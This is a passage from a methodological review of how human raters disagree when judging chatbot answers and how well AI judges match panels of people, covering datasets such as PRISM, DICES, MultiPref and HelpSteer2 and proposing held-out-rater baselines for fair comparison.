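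The statistical tests are probably overconfident. The regression includes a separate baseline for each comment but not for each rater, so 50 ratings from one unusually strict person count almost like ratings from 50 people. If lasting differences between raters account for even a tenth of the remaining variation, the true standard errors are about 2.4 times as large as the published ones. The difference between Black and Asian raters on offensiveness would then not be statistically significant, which would fit Ivey and colleagues' null result for offensiveness.

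Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with scores for the same comments in an older dataset. The average ratings of White participants correlated with the old scores at 0.66, and those of Black and Asian participants at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the older dataset largely reflects the views of White annotators.

A simpler explanation is that the White averages come from more people. Only 65 of the 262 raters belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, according to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025). A typical comment therefore had six or seven ratings from White people and perhaps one from a Black person, and an average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.29, the correlation to expect from one rater is:

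0.66 / √(6.5 / (1 + 5.5 × 0.29)) ≈ 0.42

Pei and Jurgens found almost exactly this for the smaller groups. The gap could appear even if race had no effect on anyone's ratings.

### What a group average says about one person

Even when groups really do differ, knowing a rater's group may be little help in predicting their ratings. Suppose ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of one point within each group. With a gap of 0.29 points, a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Race would explain at most about 2% of the variation in ratings. In the lynching example, where the gap was much wider, nearly a third of Black raters didn't choose "unsafe", and more than a third of White raters did.

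Treating a group's average as a description of each member is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) states in its subtitle that modelling variation in human labels "goes beyond sociodemographics".

We can also look for group differences by checking whose choices a reward model fails to predict. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset, then looked for features that predicted its accuracy on comparisons it had trained on and on those it hadn't. In PRISM, information about the rater helped only modestly to predict accuracy, and the most important feature was which language model had written each answer.

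Rater information mattered more in Community Alignment, mainly because the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other raters in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. But nearly everyone in the group came from a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. The models' worse performance could therefore come from education or from something else about that wave.

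### Which disagreements the answers allow

In PRISM, each participant had up to six conversations. Up to four models replied to each opening prompt, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked for some conversations to be about values or controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree.

Because people chose their own topics, a model could score badly with one group just because that group asked harder questions. Kirk and colleagues looked for cases where different people had asked the same thing. The people who asked whether God exists, for example, included seven who were religious and seven who were irreligious. Differences in preference persisted within clusters of similar prompts like this one. This is good evidence that topic doesn't fully explain the differences, although people who asked the same thing could still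 have seen different replies.

Model rankings also varied by region. Mistral's 7B model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a 7B Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall. However, rankings of the top ten models also differed greatly between random samples of 100 participants, so some of these regional differences may be noise.

In the US sample, the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That may be true, but the 45% figure doesn't establish it, because the same result would occur if everyone had identical tastes and the model gave the best answer to 45% of prompts.

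Their survey asked people more directly what they want. Most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The average was 54 when they were asked whether it was important for a model to reflect their values, with a standard deviation of 26. People evidently disagree about how much a chatbot's values should matter, as well as about which values it should have.

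Raters can only express a disagreement if the available answers differ on the point they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone telling a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every answer is secular, a religious rater and an atheist may pick the same one, and the data will show agreement.

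To see how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers. The researchers had selected one answer to lean towards one set of values, another to lean towards the opposite set, and a third to balance the two. Most prompts contrasted traditional with secular values, or economic and physical security with self-expression.

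The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and used an AI judge to classify the values in the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores. Four ordinary answers from one model included a traditional answer just 15% of the time. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Community Alignment uses answers generated this way, whereas PRISM uses ordinary ones and so probably understates how much its participants differ.

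If raters came in two distinct types, their scores on one of these value dimensions might form two peaks. In all five countries, the scores had a single peak near the middle, with many people on either side. This gives no reason to expect distinct types, but it doesn't rule them out, because two equally large groups with bell-shaped scores form two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. If a clustering algorithm divided such a population into groups, the groups might not match any demographic categories simply because their boundaries are arbitrary.

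The spread of scores is also hard to interpret. Each person's score on a dimension came from about seven prompts, or fewer if they chose the fourth, default answer, which the researchers excluded. If everyone had picked at random among the other three answers, the scores would still form a single peak in the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many people would appear to lean one way or the other. Only variation beyond this can reflect lasting differences in values. A direct test would check whether people who chose traditional answers on half the prompts also did so on the other half.

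### Experts and crowdworkers

In DICES, professional safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" when the crowd said "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. The disagreement looks mostly like a difference in severity, with experts applying a stricter standard.

Severity can't explain disagreements about which of two answers is better. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined these disagreements. Its main data came from MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers.

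The experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels in 23.6% of these comparisons. They chose opposite winners in 9.2%, and in the rest of the disagreements one side called a tie. Results were similar in a second dataset, MT-Bench, between the benchmark's creators and the experts they had recruited. These two groups chose opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous.

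Reversals made up between 2.5% and 29.8% of all 10,461 MultiPref comparisons, depending on how split votes were counted. Treating every split vote as a tie gives the lowest figure. It covers essentially the same 260 or so reversals as the 9.2% figure, but as a share of all comparisons.

The 9.2% figure also doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose that everyone, expert or not, has an 80% chance of choosing the more popular of two answers. Among comparisons where the two experts agree with each other and the two crowdworkers agree with each other, the two pairs would still choose opposite answers 11% of the time by chance. Jha did find that the two groups' labels differed about as often when the competing models were far apart in quality as when they were close, whereas we would expect fewer differences between far-apart models if close calls caused most of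 the disagreement. But the gap in overall quality between two models is only a rough guide to how close any two of their answers are.

At a minimum, many individual labels would change if a developer hired different raters. But when Jha ranked the six MultiPref models once with expert labels and once with crowd labels, the order was identical. The same was true of the six models in MT-Bench. A model gains from some changed labels and loses from others, so much of the effect cancels out.

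Jha argues that a ranking of more models would probably have changed. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the closest two models, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping.

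Adding models within the same range of win rates narrows the gaps between them. If the win rates are evenly spaced, the estimated probability that at least one model changes rank is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and 99.97% with twenty.

These probabilities are rough because they extrapolate from the shifts of only six models. Jha's main check is that resampling the real comparisons changed the six-model ranking 28% of the time, which matches the formula's figure for six models. But that figure assumes the models are evenly spaced, and the real ones weren't. With the real gaps, the formula would give at least 38%, which is the chance of the closest pair alone swapping. The match is therefore weak support for the exact numbers. The general argument still holds, because smaller changes in win rates are enough to reorder models that are closer together.

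The choice of raters also affects how accurate an AI judge appears to be. Jha tested three open-weight judges, two Qwen models and one Google Gemma model, on 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each, presenting the answers in both orders. When a judge's verdict was the same in both orders, it matched the crowd's label more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three judges.

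The evidence for this lean is weaker when all comparisons are included. The differences shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three are no longer clearly different from zero. The judges were also unreliable. Swapping the order of the answers reversed their choice in 24% to 45% of comparisons. When Jha changed only the output format, one judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts 47% of the time.

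The cause of the lean is unknown. Jha first suspected noise in the labels, but then the judges that were more consistent across orders should have leaned more, and they leaned less. Another possible cause, which Jha did not test, is that developers trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences. If so, the judges' agreement with the crowd would partly reflect that training.

### Do raters hold stable preferences?

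Someone who prefers an answer today might not prefer it tomorrow. Political scientists have worried about this since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently answered without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude. Others form a preference on the spot, based on what they happen to notice.

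Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI systems, for cases where one person had rated very similar material more than once. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were. An appendix gives a rate of about 55% from a much larger set of pairs.

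Neither figure cleanly measures people changing their minds, because the pairs were matched only on the prompt, and PRISM participants scored several different replies to the same prompt. A person who gives one reply 80 and a worse one 50 is being consistent. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical replies, and in 44 of those the replies also came from the same model.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined those 44 pairs by hand and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, 4 as misreadings or confusion about the task, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled opinion. One person had greeted a chatbot with "Hello" on three occasions and scored the same friendly reply 10, 50 and 100. These scores don't seem to express a lasting preference, though the person may have been scoring the reply relative to the others on the screen. The researchers selected these pairs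 for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common inconsistency is.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, provides a better test. 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts. They report that 36% of the 673 paired ratings differed by at least 15 points. However, four of the seven pairs asked for different things, and the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful than the other. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps.

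The other three pairs each contained the same request in two wordings. A person's ratings of the two wordings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. The share of gaps over 30 points ranged from 5% for a harmless question about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. The average rating also differed by 15 points between these two versions, so some of the change was common to many raters, who may have found a phrase such as "ignoring alarms" more worrying than its technical equivalent.

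Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the results. People with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others. But this analysis used a different measure, which compares how much a person's ratings vary within a topic with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who distinguishes mild from extreme requests on a topic could score as inconsistent, while someone who rates them all 100 would score as perfectly consistent. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect how finely people distinguish between prompts.

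Age, race, politics and the other personal characteristics tested hardly predicted this measure. It varied much more with the topic of the prompts than with who was rating them, so removing a few bad raters would not solve the problem.

### Which differences last

Severity is the best-supported lasting difference between raters. In DICES, the same people judged hundreds of conversations, and some were consistently more likely than others to say "unsafe". Severity estimates from the hate speech corpus show the same pattern. About 40% of the variation in DICES remains after accounting for each rater's severity and each conversation's risk. This remainder could come from mistakes, passing moods or lasting reactions to particular kinds of content, which can't be separated because no one judged the same conversation twice.

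Demographic differences between raters are mostly small, and the evidence for them is strongest when the content concerns the rater's own group, as with lynching or racial insults. In several of these datasets, how researchers recruited raters and whether the raters were professionals mattered at least as much. None of the datasets shows people falling into a few separate types, which favours models that place people along a continuum over models that sort them into classes.

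We can't yet tell from these data how much of the disagreement over chatbot answers would last. The analysis that Xu and colleagues cite attributes only a minority of it to pure error, but a choice can be free of error and still reflect a passing preference. Asking people again would help to settle this. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others between an item and its repeat, and estimate that this would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. In their example, each person rates 2,000 items, so a 5% repeat rate gives 100 repeats per person, well above the 15 to 20 they consider necessary to judge one rater's consistency.

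## Experiments comparing one AI judge with a panel of people

Comparing an AI judge with a panel requires only several people's verdicts on the same item, which many datasets contain, so nobody has to be asked the same question twice.

A judge can fall short of a panel in three ways, and each has a different remedy. Suppose six out of ten people prefer the shorter of two answers. A judge that picks the shorter answer agrees with the majority, but its verdict doesn't show that four people disagreed. This is overconfidence on a split item, and correcting it requires an estimate of the split. If the judge instead picks the longer answer here and in most similar cases, it favours one taste over the other, and a new instruction or a correction for length might help. If all ten people prefer the shorter answer because the longer one contains a false claim, a judge that picks the longer one has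 made an error, and the developer needs a more capable judge.

### Why people disagree about chatbot answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, carried out the analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that Xu and colleagues cite. Four people had compared each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five had scored each answer from 1 to 5 in HelpSteer2. Leaving aside pairs where nobody saw more than a slight difference, people disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. (The original HelpSteer2 release had left out the examples with high disagreement.)

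The researchers listed ten causes of disagreement after studying 100 disputed pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to about 160%.

| Cause | What people disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of an ambiguous prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
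| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | How cautious to be | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or say it can't be done | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer a risky request | 5% | 4% |
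| Two refusals | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake in an answer matters | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, that some raters missed or minded less than others did. It doesn't cover the raters' own slips, such as clicking the wrong button. Those can't be detected from the answers, and because two chatbot answers nearly always differ in length or format, a researcher could easily mistake a slip for a preference. The table is therefore good evidence of what people could reasonably disagree about, but weaker evidence of why any particular person dissented.

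### Choosing a winner when people split

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the two datasets and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each. One model learned from HelpSteer2's pooled labels to predict each answer's helpfulness on the five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When raters had strong and opposite preferences, the average difference was 1.34, so the model scored one answer above the other by nearly as much as when raters agreed on a winner.

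Training Bradley–Terry models on every individual vote didn't help them identify disputed pairs, even though it preserves the size of each majority. A model that had learned where people split would usually give a strongly disputed pair a smaller score gap than a pair people agreed on. These models did so only 44% of the time on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing.

One possible reason is that large differences between answers also divide people. If most raters like detail and a few hate it, a much longer answer gets a much higher score but also the strongest objections from those few. Reward models that predicted a spread of scores instead of a single score gave the right order 58% to 65% of the time, so the votes did contain some usable information.

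The researchers gave the AI judge a standard prompt from Arena-Hard, an evaluation benchmark. The judge could name a winner or declare a tie, and the table shows how often it named a winner.

| How people voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was at least as likely to name a winner when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed, so a developer can't tell from its verdicts that people are split. A single person's vote wouldn't show this either, because most people who vote on a disputed pair also name a winner. The disagreement becomes visible only when someone else votes the other way, so the developer loses this information by replacing four verdicts with one, whether that one comes from an AI or a person.

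Zhang and colleagues suggest that an ideal judge would call these pairs ties. That would be better than a confident label, but it would wrongly imply that people who strongly prefer opposite answers think the two are equally good. An estimate such as "about 60% would prefer A" would be more useful.

### Twenty-five ratings per answer

Four votes are too few to measure a split precisely. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 for each item in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 50 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a blurb introducing an invented religion. For each prompt, people rated 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of answers, for 31,250 judgments in all.

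The researchers measured how well average human ratings correlated with scores from six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score was based on how predictable the answer was under that model. The correlations were lower for the answers people disagreed about most and for answers of similar quality.

Some of this drop would occur even if the judge were equally accurate on every subset. Suppose a judge's score is the average human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the averages also have a standard deviation of one point, the correlation is 0.71. In a subset where the averages vary only half as much, the same judge's correlation is 0.45. Selecting answers of similar quality narrows the range by design. Selecting disputed answers probably narrows it too, because ratings spread across the whole scale average out near the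 middle. The most disputed subset also contains only 15 answers, 2% of the 750.

Jiang and colleagues could have used their data for a fairer test by holding out one of the 25 raters and measuring how far that person's correlation with the average of the other 24 dropped on the same answers. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether ratings of disputed answers are especially hard for models to predict or hard for anyone. The target is also the average rating, which omits the disagreement between raters.

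*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for another claim, that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence for it in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and used answers to unrelated prompts as their baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues show that 20% to 32% of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas also pass 0.8. They also reject the claim that metaphors about time fall into two clusters, and the conclusion that developers must change how they train models to get more varied answers.

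None of the critique's ten findings concerns the human ratings, so they do not affect the reported drop in correlation. But its main complaint, that a measurement means little without a suitable baseline, also applies to the rating study.

### A lean towards one taste

An AI judge's default verdicts may resemble those of one demographic group, but they can also favour a style of writing or a way of handling requests. Zhang and colleagues looked at disputed MultiPref pairs in which one answer complied with a risky request and the other refused. The judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both answers were refusals, it favoured ones that offered a solution or encouraged the user to seek professional help, and usually rejected ones that plainly stated an inability to comply.

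These figures alone don't prove that the judge is biased towards complying, because a pair counts as disputed even when raters split three to one. If most raters preferred the complying answer in most of these pairs, the judge was just agreeing with the majority. A smaller test on WildBench, another benchmark, is similarly inconclusive. Among 50 prompts that a reward model had flagged as divisive, the researchers found 21 where the disagreement was about complying or refusing. The judge preferred the complying answer in all 21, but there were no human votes to compare it with.

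Even so, a consistent policy can lower a model's score. On ambiguous prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify. A chatbot that asks first would score lower, even if half of users preferred to be asked.

### Sixty pairs of short stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a much sharper contrast between a judge and a panel. The researchers tested whether reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, write better fiction. They used 20 premises to make 60 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story by a reasoning model and one by an ordinary model from the same company. Seven students of English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story. They chose the better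 story overall and on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement.

| Pair | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic effort, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The readers barely agreed. Averaged over the six questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.070, and two readers picked the same story overall 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of their disagreement was systematic. One reader chose the reasoning model in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. If every reader had the same 55% chance of choosing it, their individual rates would have a standard deviation of about six percentage points, so the first reader was nearly four standard deviations above the average.

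The researchers' other evidence of taste is weaker. They estimated how much weight each reader gave to the five qualities, but from only 60 choices per reader. They also note that a reader's overall choice usually matched their choice on at least one quality. That could happen because readers who liked a story gave it credit for everything. They mention three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, but seven people choosing by coin toss would all agree on about one pair in 60.

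The gap between 55.2% and 98.3% is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems, because the first figure is a share of votes and the second is a share of pairs. If readers split 60/40 in favour of the same model on every pair, a judge that always followed the majority would choose that model 100% of the time. This could partly explain the GPT results. The DeepSeek results are much harder to explain this way, because readers slightly preferred V3 while the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. On overall preference, the judge agreed with the readers on only 30% of the DeepSeek pairs. With 20 pairs, that isn't clearly worse than chance, but it is far below what a validated judge should achieve.

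The judge combined five configurations of Llama and Qwen models, which rated each story separately from 1 to 5. It had passed a validation on an older set of stories, where its ratings had a correlation of 0.644 with average human ratings. The researchers had chosen the configurations on those same stories, so the figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge. The older set was also easier because it mixed stories by people with ones by much weaker models, and the differences in quality were large enough for human averages to be moderately reliable. Success on that set doesn't show that the judge can distinguish two well-written stories, or that readers would agree on which is better.

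The method also made the judge look more certain than it was. Its ratings favoured R1 over V3 by only 0.21 points on average, about two-fifths of its preference for GPT-5 over GPT-4o. Picking whichever story scored higher turned that difference into a 95% preference for R1. A developer who kept the scores would at least have seen that the judge rated the two DeepSeek models closer together than the two GPT models.

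All five configurations favoured the reasoning models, so combining them didn't remove this preference. One possible cause is sentence length. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. Readers also tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences, so the judge's preference may partly reflect a taste it shared with them. Sentence length can't explain the DeepSeek results, where it hardly differed.

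Seven students at one university can't establish what readers in general prefer. The researchers also estimate that, for one pair of models, the study could reliably detect only differences of 13 points or more. The judge's near-unanimous preference far exceeds that threshold, but the readers' slight preference for GPT-5 doesn't.

### Ranking data-science agents

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared people and AI judges on a more technical task in *DSArena*. DSArena is a website where users submit their own data and a question about it. Two AI agents each produce a full analysis, usually with charts and a report, and the user picks the better one without knowing which model made it. The researchers collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models, then gave 500 of the comparisons to three AI judges.

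The judges agreed with the users' votes 66% to 67% of the time. We can't say whether that is good, because only one person voted on each comparison. For example, 67% would be excellent if 70% of users would choose the more popular report in each pair. A judge that always chose the popular report would then match 70% of votes, and a second user would match only 58%.

The pattern of disagreements is more informative, because random votes wouldn't favour particular features. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the average judge. They also had a stronger preference than the judges for reports with more pages. The judges more often chose analyses with more tool calls (steps such as running code or opening a file), and they stressed validation and statistical support in their written explanations.

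In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the report they considered more correct in 68% to 78% of these cases. Users did so in 40.5%. But nobody independently checked which report was more correct, so the result partly shows that judges follow their own assessments. If those assessments were right, some users may have chosen a flawed analysis because its charts were clearer, and the judge's lean would be an advantage. (The judges that Jha tested leaned towards crowdworkers rather than experts, so judges don't always lean towards rigour.)

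The three judges' verdicts also ranked the 12 models differently from the users' verdicts, with rank correlations of 0.455, 0.538 and 0.643. Some of this mismatch is sampling noise, because each model appeared in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons on average. A second group of users voting on the same comparisons would also have produced a somewhat different ranking. With only 12 models, the differences between the three correlations are too small to show which judge is best.

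### The best case for a judge

A panel is a demanding standard for an AI judge, since many developers would otherwise pay one person to rate each item. For them, the best argument for AI judges is that a judge can match a panel's pooled label at least as well as a single person does. This is plausible because an AI judge doesn't get tired or click the wrong button.

Some tests support replacing human raters with a single AI judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge decided whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines whether chatbots keep, change or drop a claim when a user disagrees with them. Agreement on this, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.52 between the judge and a person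 and 0.54 between two people. Both tests are fair in that they compare the judge with individuals.

Comparisons with a pooled label are harder to interpret. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three software datasets that include individual ratings. In one, six people had rated 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers write about changes to their code, on how well each explained what had changed and why. GPT-4's ratings of the "why" had an alpha of 0.75 with the median human rating, while the alpha among the six people was 0.69. A person compared with the median would also have scored higher than 0.69, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4 was the better rater.

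### Giving the person the same test

A judge that is no better than a person can seem to beat people if it is compared with a pooled label while they are compared with each other. Suppose six people answer yes or no about each item, and each person independently has a 70% chance of giving the more popular answer. Two of them agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the pooled label is the majority vote of five people, it is the popular answer 83.7% of the time, because individual departures tend to cancel out. A judge that behaves exactly like a seventh person therefore matches the label 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.837 + 0.3 × 0.163).

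A fair comparison scores a person against the same target as the AI judge. When one of the six people is held out and the other five are pooled to form the label, that person also matches it 63% of the time. The label must exclude the person's own vote. A member of a five-person panel matches the panel's majority 75% of the time, partly because their own vote counts toward that majority.

Choosing disputed items creates a separate problem that this baseline doesn't solve. Suppose a study keeps only the items on which the six people split three to three. Whichever person is held out, the other five voted three to two against that person's answer, so people score 0%. The judge's answers played no part in choosing the items, so the judge scores 50% against the same labels, as a coin toss would.

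At the other extreme, selecting items on which all six people agree makes the judge look worse than it is. Each person matches the others 100% of the time on these items, while the judge, which is just as good, matches them only about 70% of the time.

He and colleagues applied the held-out baseline to the commit messages. They counted a message as disputed if its highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

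| Ratings | GPT-4 and the pooled label | People with each other | One person and the others' pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why", all messages | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| "Why", disputed messages | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| "What", all messages | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| "What", disputed messages | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Across all messages, GPT-4's apparent lead on the "why" ratings becomes a small deficit. On disputed messages, its lead shrinks from more than 0.2 to 0.06, which isn't statistically significant. When one group of raters determined which messages were disputed and another provided the comparison ratings, the lead was 0.03.

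The effect of selection was larger for summaries of computer code, which three people had rated. On the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out baseline by 0.43 when rating how adequate the content was. He and colleagues then used two of the three raters to identify disputed summaries and treated the third as the judge. This human judge led by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead, which had seemed to show superhuman judgment, was smaller on the same summaries, at 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

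On all three datasets, the best judges from the original studies scored below a held-out person overall, although the difference wasn't significant for code readability. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the original judges. The main exception was code readability, where two systems that combine ratings from several AI agents did as well as a held-out person. People agreed very little about readability (alpha 0.23), so a held-out person was easier to match.

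The best case therefore holds for some tasks. GPT-4 was nearly as good as a person at rating the "why" of a commit message, but much worse at rating the "what". But even a judge that passes the held-out test can't replace a panel, because a perfect copy of one typical rater would pass it while reproducing only that person's tastes.

### Errors when people agree

Items on which all the human raters agree best show the judge's errors, because differences in taste can't explain why the judge disagrees. GPT-4-turbo's alpha with unanimous human ratings of content adequacy was only 0.63 for Java summaries and 0.68 for Python. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did no better on average, with scores from 0.52 to 0.68.

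People score 1.00 here only because of how the researchers selected the items. He and colleagues checked this on the commit messages by using five raters to select the messages with unanimous ratings, then testing the sixth rater on them. The sixth rater's agreement was 0.93 for the "what" ratings and 0.76 for the "why" ratings. GPT-4 was still significantly worse, so selection doesn't fully explain its errors.

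Many of these errors are about degree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, the judge's agreement with them was 0.63 on a multi-point scale but 0.93 on a yes/no version. Similarly, in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, when two people agreed on which of four things had happened to the chatbot's claim, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, even though its overall kappa was nearly as high as theirs. Merging the four options into keeping or dropping the claim raised the match to 85.2%. A developer who needs only a yes or no may be able to tolerate such errors, and calibration may fix some of them.

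When people's scores agree closely, disagreement among them is unlikely to be the main reason an AI judge's scores differ much from theirs. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, nine people scored 300 responses, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967.

He and colleagues also propose a single score for ranking judges, on which random ratings get 0 and human agreement gets 1. It gives most weight to items that people agree on. For example, disputed messages make up half of the "why" ratings but carry only 17% of the weight. The score is therefore useful for detecting clear errors, but much less useful for checking how a judge handles disagreement between people.

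They recommend that people keep reviewing contested items. To follow this advice, a developer has to know which items are contested before paying people to rate them. The judge in *Diverging Preferences* couldn't identify them, since it named a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. Disagreement among several AI judges was a poor guide to which of Cong and colleagues' news summaries were contested. A developer could instead collect several human votes on each item in a random sample, see which kinds of prompt divide people, and send more prompts of those kinds to human raters.

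## Experiments that try to make AI judges represent many raters

A developer who can't afford several human votes on every item might try to make AI judges disagree the way people do. Researchers have tried giving a judge a demographic profile, combining the votes of different models, and showing a judge one person's past decisions.

### Giving the judge a demographic profile

A developer can try to estimate how Black raters would judge a comment by telling the judge to answer as a Black rater. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* on 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models used five-point scales to rate the offensiveness of POPQUORN's comments, the politeness of its emails and the intimacy of a set of tweets. Twelve models were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them to follow requests. The other 11 were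 base models, earlier versions trained only to predict text.

The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to each of the five ratings with the distribution of ratings from people in the group. They measured the difference using earth mover's distance, the average number of steps that ratings must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For one comment about laws restricting women's bodies, four men gave ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but turning the men's ratings into the women's means moving both 2s down one step and one 3 up two steps. That is four steps for four ratings, so the distance is 1.

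When given no profile, the models came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. The instruction-tuned models were on average about 0.2 steps further from Black raters' ratings than from White raters', and the base models about 0.36 steps further. Neither kind was noticeably closer to one gender's ratings than the other's.

As with Pei and Jurgens' correlations, part of this gap could come from the smaller number of Black raters. Suppose Black and White raters are equally likely to give a comment a 2 or a 3, and a model predicts exactly that. If only one Black person rated the comment, the distance is always 0.5. With six White raters, it averages 0.16. The model would seem 0.34 steps further from Black raters, although the groups don't differ. When Occhipinti and colleagues matched the numbers of raters, the gaps shrank, but the order held for the instruction-tuned models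 and most base models, so the direction of the default is better established than its size. The artefact affects instruction-tuned models less because they put most of their probability on one or two ratings.

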